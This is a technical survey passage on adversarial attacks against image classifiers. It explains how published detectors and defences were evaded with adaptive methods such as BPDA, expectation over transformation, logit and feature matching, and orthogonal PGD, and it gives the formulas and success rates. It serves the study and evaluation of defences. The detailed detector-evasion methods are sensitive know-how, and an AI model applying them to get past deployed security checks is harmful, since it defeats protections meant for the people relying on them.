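Here $\hat K$ is the density and $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log\hat K$ over the training images, not a limit on pixel changes. If the median is 2 and an altered image scores 5, the extra loss is 3, which pushes the search to move the image closer to real examples of its new label. Once the image is more typical than half of the training images, the extra loss is zero and no longer affects the search.

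The attack had two stages. The first used the ordinary attack to produce an image that the network mislabelled but the detector would usually catch. The second started from that image and minimised the full formula until the detector no longer caught it. Using two stages let the attacker choose one value of $c$ for changing the label and another for evading detection. To save time, the attack computed the density from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of the whole set, and the resulting images still evaded the real detector.

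The attack worked, but it had to distort the images more than the other attacks did. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, or from about 19 to about 35 on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly across the pixels, which is enough for people to begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner thought the attack needed more distortion because the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features, and earlier work had found similar methods fairly resistant on MNIST. The same detector gave no protection on CIFAR-10.

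Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector by putting its uncertainty $U(x)$, minus the detector's threshold, in place of $Z_D$ in their function $G$ and running the attack as before. The detector still caught 60% of the images, because $U$ depends on the softmax probabilities instead of the logits, so no single value of $c$ worked throughout the search.

Their second attempt left $U$ out. Uncertainty is low when the network gives the same answer whichever units are missing. So they drew $K$ random dropout patterns, fixed them to get $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and minimised the sum of the logit-margin losses:

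$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If all of these networks label the image "truck", a new random dropout pattern will very probably do the same, and the uncertainty will be close to zero. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 98% of images. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that dropout catches most informed attackers.

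They give distortions with and without the detector for five of the ten:

| Detector | Dataset | Average L2 distortion, no detector | Average L2 distortion, evading the detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (additional class) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues (separate network) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen and colleagues (side network on activations) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
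| Feinman and colleagues (density) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Feinman and colleagues (dropout) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Feinman and colleagues (dropout) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about fivefold |

Carlini and Wagner describe dropout's 3.68 as the largest distortion that any detector required, but their own figure for density is higher. Dropout did cause by far the largest relative increase on CIFAR-10, but the distortion there was 1.1, a change of about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, which people cannot see. Carlini and Wagner still called dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work. To beat dropout, an attacker with full access had to find images that work on many networks at once, which is about as hard as attacking a network without seeing its weights.

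### High confidence against intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues published the LID detector after this study, and their own attack on the version that reads every layer had a success rate of zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this was a sign that the attack had got stuck, because it was allowed unlimited distortion. With no limit, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a photograph of a truck, which the classifier labels "truck" and the detector accepts as real.

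Athalye and colleagues also found why the attack got stuck. The gradient of the LID estimate shows how to change an image's distances to its current nearest neighbours. As the image moves, other training images become its nearest neighbours, and the earlier gradient points the wrong way. The attack ended with images that either kept their correct label or triggered the detector.

Athalye and colleagues ran an ordinary high-confidence attack on the classifier, ignoring the detector and making no attempt to repair the gradient, and then ran the detector on the resulting images. They tested two versions of the detector, one that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and one that they trained themselves on the fast gradient sign method. With no pixel value changed by more than 0.015, about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector flagged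 only 3% of the adversarial images, compared with 2% of unaltered images.

Those figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main table gives an accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031, which looks odd because a larger limit can only help the attacker. The table may also count the roughly 3% of attacks that the detector caught as failed attacks, but the paper does not explain the difference. The detector failed at both limits.

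A likely reason is that LID had been measuring closeness to a class boundary. An image near a boundary has the mixed neighbours that Ma and colleagues expected of all adversarial images, but a high-confidence image lies deep inside the wrong class's region, where most of its neighbours belong to that class. Athalye and colleagues left open whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Ma and colleagues told them that LID was meant for studying adversarial examples and never as a defence.

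### Copying the activations of a real image

So far each detector needed an attack designed around its weakness. Feature matching is more general. The attacker picks a legitimate image $x_t$ from another class and changes $x$ until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of $x_t$. If the match is close, anything computed from the representation, including the label and the detector's score, will be similar to the result for $x_t$. The attacker doesn't need the detector's formula or its gradient.

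Tramèr and colleagues used this against Roth's noise test. For a network and a distortion limit at which Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, they first worked out why ordinary attacks fail. Leaving aside the normalisation, the shift that the test measures for a predicted class $y$ and a rival class $z$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_z-Z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{s_1}\;+\;\underbrace{Z(x)_y-Z(x)_z}_{s_2}$$

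The part $s_1$ is large if noise often changes the label, and $s_2$ is large if the classifier is very sure of its label without noise. For a real photograph of a truck, the two roughly cancel. Suppose the logits are 12 for truck and 4 for cat without noise, and average 11.8 and 4.1 with noise. Then $s_2$ is 8, $s_1$ is −7.7, and the sum is 0.3.

Each standard attack fails on one of the parts. The attack that looks for the smallest change might produce logits of 7.1 for truck and 7.0 for cat. Noise easily tips such an image back to cat, say with logits of 5 and 8, and the two logits change by a total of 3.1. PGD might push the truck logit to 30 with cat at 5. If noise brings these to 18 and 7, truck still wins, but the total change is 14. Roth and colleagues had tested their detector against PGD averaged over many noise samples, which lowers $s_1$ by making the wrong label survive noise but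 doesn't stop $s_2$ from becoming abnormally large.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave the attack a different goal. They took a legitimate image $x_t$ of another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered image would have the logits of a real truck, with a real truck's level of confidence. The classifier gave the wrong label every time. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it combined ten kinds, since combining them forced it to use looser thresholds to keep false alarms down. Then they matched the logits on average over many noisy copies of the image, which took care of $s_1$ too. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged legitimate images. *Are Odds Really Odd?* had described a very similar attack independently.

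Tramèr and colleagues thought that logit matching would probably fail if the noise test protected an adversarially trained classifier, because such classifiers make it hard to give one image the logits of another with a small change. They left open how strong that combination would be.

Feature matching also worked against a more complicated design. Yingzhen Li and colleagues proposed "generative classifiers" in 2019. For each label, the classifier draws random codes for the image, uses them to reconstruct the image and the label, and scores how well the reconstruction fits. It then picks the label with the best score. Li and colleagues added a detector that rejects an image if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for that class. On CIFAR-10, the system works on features from a middle layer of an ordinary pretrained network. Standard attacks had failed to reduce its accuracy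 to zero even at unusually large distortions.

Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in the score, the one for the label, varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks. They then tried to evade the detector as well. Minimising its statistic directly was slow and did not work, but matching the logits that the system reconstructs to those of a legitimate image from another class succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

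They then noticed a simpler attack, which is to minimise $\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$ and ignore the rest of the system. Here $\Phi(x)$ stands for the middle-layer features. This attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each attack of this kind succeeded with a probability of about 90%. The system draws its codes at random and gets about 10% of unaltered MNIST images wrong. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws and used a simpler attack on the label term, they reached 100%.

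Matching activations at one layer constrains only that layer and those after it. Two images with identical activations at layer 10 can still differ at layer 3, and a detector that reads layer 3 might pick up the difference. To evade it, an attacker has to match earlier layers too, while keeping the changes to the image just as small, which should be harder. However, attackers still evaded the LID detector, which reads every layer.

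Another way to make evasion harder is to combine tests with opposing requirements. Hu and colleagues (2019) flagged an image if random noise changed its class probabilities too much, which catches images near a decision boundary, or if an attack needed too many steps to change its label, which catches images far from one. They expected no adversarial example to pass both tests. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched the straight line between it and the original image, moving towards the boundary when the point was too far from it and back again when it was too close. They often found a point that passed both tests.

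### Keeping the two goals from undoing each other

Most attacks on a classifier and detector together use a weighted sum of the two losses, as Metzen and colleagues had done with their $\lambda$. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identified a problem with this approach that they called perturbation waste. The search can use up its limited perturbation budget on evading the detector further while the classifier still labels the image correctly, or on fooling the classifier further while the detector still flags the image. The right weight differs between images and can change during a single search.

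Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight that balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. In the simpler version of their attack, which they call selective, each step pursues only one of these goals. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the step follows the gradient $a$ of the classifier's loss. If it does, the step follows the gradient $b$ of the detector's score.

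This can still go in circles if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step on the classifier undoes the last step on the detector. The orthogonal version removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal:

$$a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b\quad\text{(label not yet wrong)}\qquad\qquad b-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a\quad\text{(label already wrong)}$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gradients are $a=(-2,1)$ for the classifier's loss and $b=(1,0)$ for the detector's score. Moving down $a$ raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which increases the detector's score by 2 per unit of step size. Here $a\cdot b=-2$, so the first formula gives $(-2,1)+2\,(1,0)=(0,1)$, and moving down this new direction lowers only the second pixel. For small steps, the attack still makes progress on the label, with the classifier's loss falling by 1 instead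 of 5 per unit of step size, and the detector's score does not change.

They tried both versions on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, two of which read activations. During training, the honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier that are easy for attacks to find, and then flags any image whose activations resemble the ones those patterns cause. Dense-layer analysis trains a second classifier to separate the activations of attacks from those of legitimate images, much as in Metzen's design. The sensitivity detector compares the predictions of two versions of the classifier, and the steganalysis detector uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the results below, an attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, lets the image through.

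| Detector | Dataset | Attack success in the designers' tests | Bryniarski and colleagues, limit 0.01 | Bryniarski and colleagues, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Bryniarski and colleagues report that their attacks reduced the detectors' accuracy to 0% with a 0% detection rate. That holds for the larger limit on pixel changes, about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and a 5% false positive rate. At the smaller limit, the selective version of the attack evaded dense-layer analysis 83% of the time and the orthogonal version only 37%, the widest gap for any of the detectors. Anyone who had tried only the orthogonal version would have thought the detector much stronger than it is. Even with the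 detector rejecting half of all legitimate images, 44% of attacks succeeded at the smaller limit and 86.5% at the larger.

The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network that has usable gradients. They worked from the designers' own models for the honeypot defence and dense-layer analysis, and the designers confirmed that the adversarial images evaded detection.

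### Adaptive tests of newer detectors

Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2020 nearly all newly published defences came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, compared with almost none in 2017. Designers of detectors have been slower to adopt the practice. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), many still used weak attacks that ignored the detector, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as the predominant practice. Simply using more attacks lowers the reported performance. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) counted an image as detected only if the detector recognised all of several attacks on it, and leading detectors performed poorly.

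The detectors of 2025 and 2026 vary in whether they were tested against attackers who knew about them. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 statistics of an image's frequencies, edges and textures and passes them to a small classifier. Its main tests use the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and a ready-made collection of adversarial images, none of which takes the detector into account. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a detector that follows an image's features from layer to layer and compares the path with the typical path for each class. Its adversarial images come from a variant of PGD that targets only the classifier. Such results are comparable with those of 2017 and give little evidence of how a detector would perform against an informed attacker.

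In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) train small networks, using only legitimate images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. An image is suspicious if the reconstruction fails badly at a few layers. The idea comes from comparing altered images with their originals across 12 combinations of dataset and network. On average, the change in activations grew abnormally between one layer and the next for 88% of attacked images but only 4% of harmlessly transformed ones. This evidence has the same weakness as that of 2017, since it describes the images that particular attacks produce, but Yun and colleagues also tested the detector against adaptive attacks and at low false positive rates.

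*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses models that process both pictures and text, also includes an adaptive evaluation. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) study how to keep a hidden-layer detector when its owner replaces the classifier. Their adaptive evaluation used four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Their main finding is that a transferred detector has a higher AUC overall than one trained from scratch on the new classifier. This comparison does not show how many attacks either detector would stop in real use.

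In all three cases, the detector's designers ran the adaptive attacks themselves. Ma and colleagues and Roth and colleagues also attacked their own detectors, and reported that the detectors withstood the attacks. The designers of almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke had reported the same after attacking their own defences.

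## Defences that hid the gradient and how they were broken

Designers who attack their own defence usually use PGD or a similar method that follows the gradient. These attacks can fail when the gradient is zero, wrong or random, even if many adversarial examples lie nearby. Li and Li had relied on this to protect their cascade. By 2018 several defences for the classifier itself worked the same way, some by design and some by accident.

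Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network whose logits are rounded very finely, say to the nearest 0.001. Almost every image keeps its label, so almost all the adversarial examples remain. But the rounded logits now change in steps, so their gradient is zero on each step and does not exist at the edges. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never changes. An attacker can estimate the slope with a finite difference, which means computing the logits at two points far enough apart to lie on different steps and dividing the change in the logits by the distance between the points. An attacker with the weights can also delete the rounding.

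The general name for this effect is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design necessarily causes it. Gradient masking also covers networks that learn misleading gradients during training.

Designers can mask gradients without meaning to. Verma and Swami (2019) combined several networks by passing each output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and then taking logarithms. These operations largely cancel out mathematically, but limited numerical precision makes the gradients unstable. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and a logarithm, switched to the logit-margin loss and targeted every wrong class several times, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

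The original results had already suggested that the attack was too weak. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which would leave a classifier with ten equally common classes at most 10% accurate.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered if it is missing or wrong because some step of the computation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Guo and colleagues (2018) proposed defences that clean up an image before classifying it, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, both of which round numbers. With the strongest clean-ups, an ImageNet classifier still labelled over 60% of images correctly under the best attack they tried.

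Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the clean-up and $f$ an ordinary network. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))=J_g(x)^\top\;\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the table of derivatives of each output pixel of $g$ with respect to each input pixel. The second factor is no trouble, because $f$ is an ordinary network. The first is zero almost everywhere, because of the rounding. But a clean-up has to leave pictures recognisable, so $g(x)\approx x$. Over distances larger than the rounding steps, $g$ behaves like a function that returns its input unchanged, whose derivative table is the identity matrix. Putting that in place of $J_g$ gives

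$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the network's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned one. Suppose $g$ rounds pixels to the nearest 0.1, a pixel is at 0.63, and the network's loss rises as its input rises. The true gradient through $g$ is zero, so standard PGD leaves the pixel at 0.63. The approximate gradient is positive, so three steps of 0.01 raise the pixel to 0.66. $g$ now rounds it to 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the loss rises.

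Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It works for any layer without a useful gradient, at the start of the network or inside it. The attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the layer, runs the real layer when computing the output, and uses the smooth function's derivatives when computing the gradient. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

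Using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes would be simpler, but the attack would then target a different network. If the identity replaced the clean-up on both passes, for example, the attack would target the undefended network, and the real clean-up might then remove the changes. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and, against another, many times less effective than replacing it only on the backward pass.

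Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG compression and colour reduction using the identity as the smooth function. Guo's other clean-ups also use randomness, so they combined BPDA with the averaging method described below. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every image received the attacker's chosen wrong label. They add that the clean-up that rebuilds the picture from patches of other images may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

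### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. They tried to break the linearity at the input by replacing each pixel value with a row of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad k=1,\dots,l$$

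With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the row of ones lengthens as the value rises, like the column in a thermometer. The code for 0.62 is the same, but the code for 0.59 is 1111100000. Most tiny changes to a pixel therefore leave the network's input unchanged, and a few flip one digit.

By changing pixels by up to 0.031, an attacker can still push any pixel within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds between 0 and 1 across that threshold. If pixel values were evenly spread, that would be more than half of the pixels. But the attacker loses the gradient, because $\tau$ is flat everywhere except at the thresholds.

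Buckman and colleagues could not run ordinary PGD on a network with thermometer encoding, so they designed an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent, which searches over the encoded inputs. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031, a network defended only by the encoding kept about 50% accuracy against this attack. Adversarial training with seven steps of the attack raised accuracy to 79.16%, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defence.

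In their own tests, images made by attacking a different network, one with ordinary adversarial training, cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%. These transfer attacks did more damage than an attack with full access to the network. Full access can only help an attacker, so the full-access attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the function

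$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

Rounding each entry of $\hat\tau$ up to a whole number gives $\tau$. (Their paper says "floor", but rounding down would give zero at every position.) For $x=0.66$ and ten levels, $\hat\tau$ is 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros, which round up to 1111110000.

The derivative of $\hat\tau_k$ is 1 where the pixel is above the threshold and 0 where it is below, so the approximate gradient for a pixel is the sum of the network's gradients at the digits that are currently 1:

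$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\approx\sum_{k:\,x>k/l}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, this adds up the first six. The sum is only a rough guide because it leaves out the seventh digit, which would switch on next if the pixel were raised far enough, but it was good enough when averaged over many steps. The network without adversarial training fell from 50% accuracy to 0% at the same limit, and to 1% at half the limit, which is no better than an undefended network.

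The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without thermometer encoding keeps 47% at this limit, so adding the encoding made the network worse. The reason lies in what adversarial training minimises. Mądry and colleagues had written it as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N}\ell(x+\delta;\,y;\,F_\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $F_\theta$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the loss for the worst permitted change to an image. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the training runs an attack and uses whatever the attack finds. If the attack is weak, the training minimises something smaller than the true worst-case loss. The network then learns to label the images the weak attack produces and gets little practice on the worse ones that it misses. Tramèr and colleagues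 later found the same thing in many defences that combine a new idea with adversarial training.

### Random gradients

A defence can also make the gradient change each time it is computed. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients stochastic. Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero on every run, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to keep the network accurate. Each run therefore produces a different gradient. Dhillon and colleagues tested their defence only with single-step attacks.

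What the attacker wants is an image that fools the network on average over its randomness. Let $t$ be one random draw and $f_t$ the classifier it produces. Because an average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f_t(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f_t(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{t_i}(x)$$

To attack a randomised defence, the attacker runs the network $n$ times, averages the gradients and takes a step. This is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Suppose the gradient for some pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the rest. A single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has the wrong sign about 2% of the time.

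Athalye and colleagues broke activation pruning by averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% with a limit of 0.031.

Xie and colleagues (2018) randomised the image before it reached the network. Their defence resizes a 299-by-299 ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. When they attacked a small fixed set of these combinations at once, the defended network still had 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible.

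Their attack had fitted its images to the fixed set of combinations, so other combinations could undo the changes. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step, which avoided going through all 12,528. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the network gave every image the attack's target label, even though an attack counted as a success only if it fooled the network in all ten runs.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

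Some defences run a long computation before classifying, in which each step uses the previous step's result. The chain rule then computes the gradient by multiplying one factor per step. If every factor is about 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if every factor is about 1.1, it is about 14,000. An attack can't use gradients that shrink this way, called vanishing gradients, or gradients that grow this way, called exploding gradients.

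PixelDefend (Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to replace the input with an approximation of the most probable image within a small distance of it. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that nobody could attack the whole system, because its gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. BPDA replaces this computation with a simple approximation on the backward pass, which brought accuracy down to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more protection than adversarial training alone.

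The remedy that Athalye and colleagues designed for this case is a change of variables. Suppose again that the defence is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is a long optimisation that moves the input onto some set of "clean" images. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs are all in that set already, so that $g$ leaves them alone:

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\big(g(h(z))\big)=f\big(h(z)\big)$$

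The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of pixels. The defence leaves every image in this search unchanged, so the gradient only has to pass through $h$ and $f$.

Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues, 2018) fits this description neatly. It trains a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify $x$, it searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead. Here $h$ is $G$ itself, and the attack minimises

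$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

On MNIST this found adversarial examples for every image tried, with about one and a half times the distortion needed on the undefended network. The generator can therefore produce images that look like the right digit but that the classifier gets wrong, so replacing an input with the nearest generated image would not help.

However, this attack did not work on Defense-GAN as built. The defence searches imperfectly for the closest $z$, so it shifts even images that $G$ produced, and the shift undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy only to 55%. They did not consider this real protection, because the principle behind the defence fails completely and only its imperfections kept the attack from succeeding more often. This was the only one of the seven cases where an attack on the working system succeeded less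 than half the time.

### The nine defences of 2018

These examples come from a survey of defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen papers on defences, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each of the nine under the conditions its own paper had set. The table gives each defence's accuracy without any adversarial training that its designers suggested adding.

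| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Limit on changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Intrinsic-dimensionality detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input clean-ups | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
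| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The limits marked L2 are scaled by image size, so their units differ from those in the earlier sections. The Defense-GAN limit corresponds to an unscaled L2 distortion of about 4. The limits not marked L2 are L-infinity limits.

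Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of those completely and Defense-GAN partially. PixelDefend's 9% accuracy counts as a complete break because guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The detector in the table is the LID detector from the previous section.

A successful attack needs less justification than a claim of robustness, because anyone can check the adversarial images. In slides for a talk on this work, Athalye and Carlini (2018) say that they first reproduced each paper's original results using its weaker attacks, and that they showed their own results to its authors. They also released their code.

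### Why adversarial training held

The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training (Na and colleagues, 2018) trains one network, attacks it, and adds the resulting images to the training set of a second one. It survived only in the sense that Na and colleagues had claimed little for it. They reported about 15% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack at a limit of 0.015, where Mądry's network keeps over 70%.

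Athalye and Carlini could not break Mądry's defence, which trains the network on adversarial images. The defence adds nothing to the network that would disturb a gradient. The attack used in training was also about as strong as the attacks used in testing, so the network had trained on the right kind of images. Attacks on it succeed on some images, and on more as the perturbation limit grows, as expected when gradients are not masked. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for signs of masked gradients before publishing.

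Adversarial training still gave limited protection, though later versions did better. Athalye and colleagues point out that others had found it hard to scale to ImageNet, and that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

### Five warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues used this work to identify five signs that a defence is masking gradients. Each is a result that could not occur if the attacks were working properly.

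- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, although an iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack does.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, as they did against thermometer encoding.
- An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images. Defense-GAN showed this sign in its designers' own tests, where an unlimited attack fooled at most 30% of images.
- Random changes within the limit, perhaps 100,000 of them, turn up adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
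- A much larger limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of five signs might miss some cases. Researchers nevertheless began to use it as a test, and claimed that a defence with none of the signs was robust for some reason other than masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample.

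Popovic and colleagues used the example of Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much noise to use during adversarial training. It had passed the checklist in the 2019 paper that proposed it. They trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Against ordinary ten-step PGD, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and the one with noise in its weights 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the accuracy of the network with noise fell to 44.5%.

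They tried several ways of adding the noise, two limits and two kinds of network, one of them a transformer. In every case, the noisy network did better than the plain one against ordinary PGD but worse against PGD with averaged gradients. The drop was a few percentage points, and the noisy networks kept most of what they had gained from adversarial training. They were also more accurate on unaltered images. But the entire apparent gain in robustness from the noise came from masking, which the checklist had not detected.

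A defence that shows one of these signs is probably masking gradients, but a defence that shows none may be masking them too. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that uses averaged gradients to the test, though they say even this may not catch every case.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed the defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* to resist the attacks that had broken the defences of 2018. Those attacks used averaging against random defences and smooth approximations against defences with rounding. The new defence has no randomness, and they argued that no smooth approximation of it would work.

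Most networks replace negative activations with zero. Xiao and colleagues instead keep the $k$ largest activations in a layer and set all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 3.0, 2.10, 2.09 and 0.5, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 3.0, 2.10, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third number to 2.11, the next layer receives 3.0, 0, 2.11 and 0. If a unit in that layer has a weight of 1 on the second input and −1 on the third, its sum drops by 4.21. This drop may change which activations are largest in that layer, and the same can happen in each later layer.

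Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the change in input needed to alter the set of largest activations. In a wide network, almost any tiny step by an attacker therefore causes a jump. Such a network can still be trained, they explained, because the training loss adds up thousands of images and an adjustment to the weights changes the active set for only a few of them, so the total varies smoothly. They knew of no smooth function that resembles the jumps and could be used for BPDA. Even if one existed, they argued, it would have to stand in for every layer, and its errors would accumulate.

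Xiao and colleagues kept the largest tenth of the activations in each layer and tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Without adversarial training, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks and their network had 13.1%. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% and 50.7%, though Tramèr and colleagues give the second as 50.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 78.9%. Xiao and colleagues also checked for one of the five warning signs of gradient masking. They saw no sign of it, because images transferred from other networks, including a separately trained copy, did less damage than direct attacks.

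Tramèr and colleagues thought this check was weak. Two networks with the same design can learn very different internal representations if they start training from different random weights, and adversarial examples then transfer badly between them. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Black-box attacks that query the defended model itself are much stronger. Some use only the final label, and can still match gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

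They began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps where the original tests had used at most 40. The loss jumped around with no reliable trend, and the attack found adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one as they moved an image in a random direction by up to 0.1% of the pixel range. The gap stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps. The gradient at any point therefore describes only the flat stretch the image is on, but the attacker needs to know how the gap changes beyond it.

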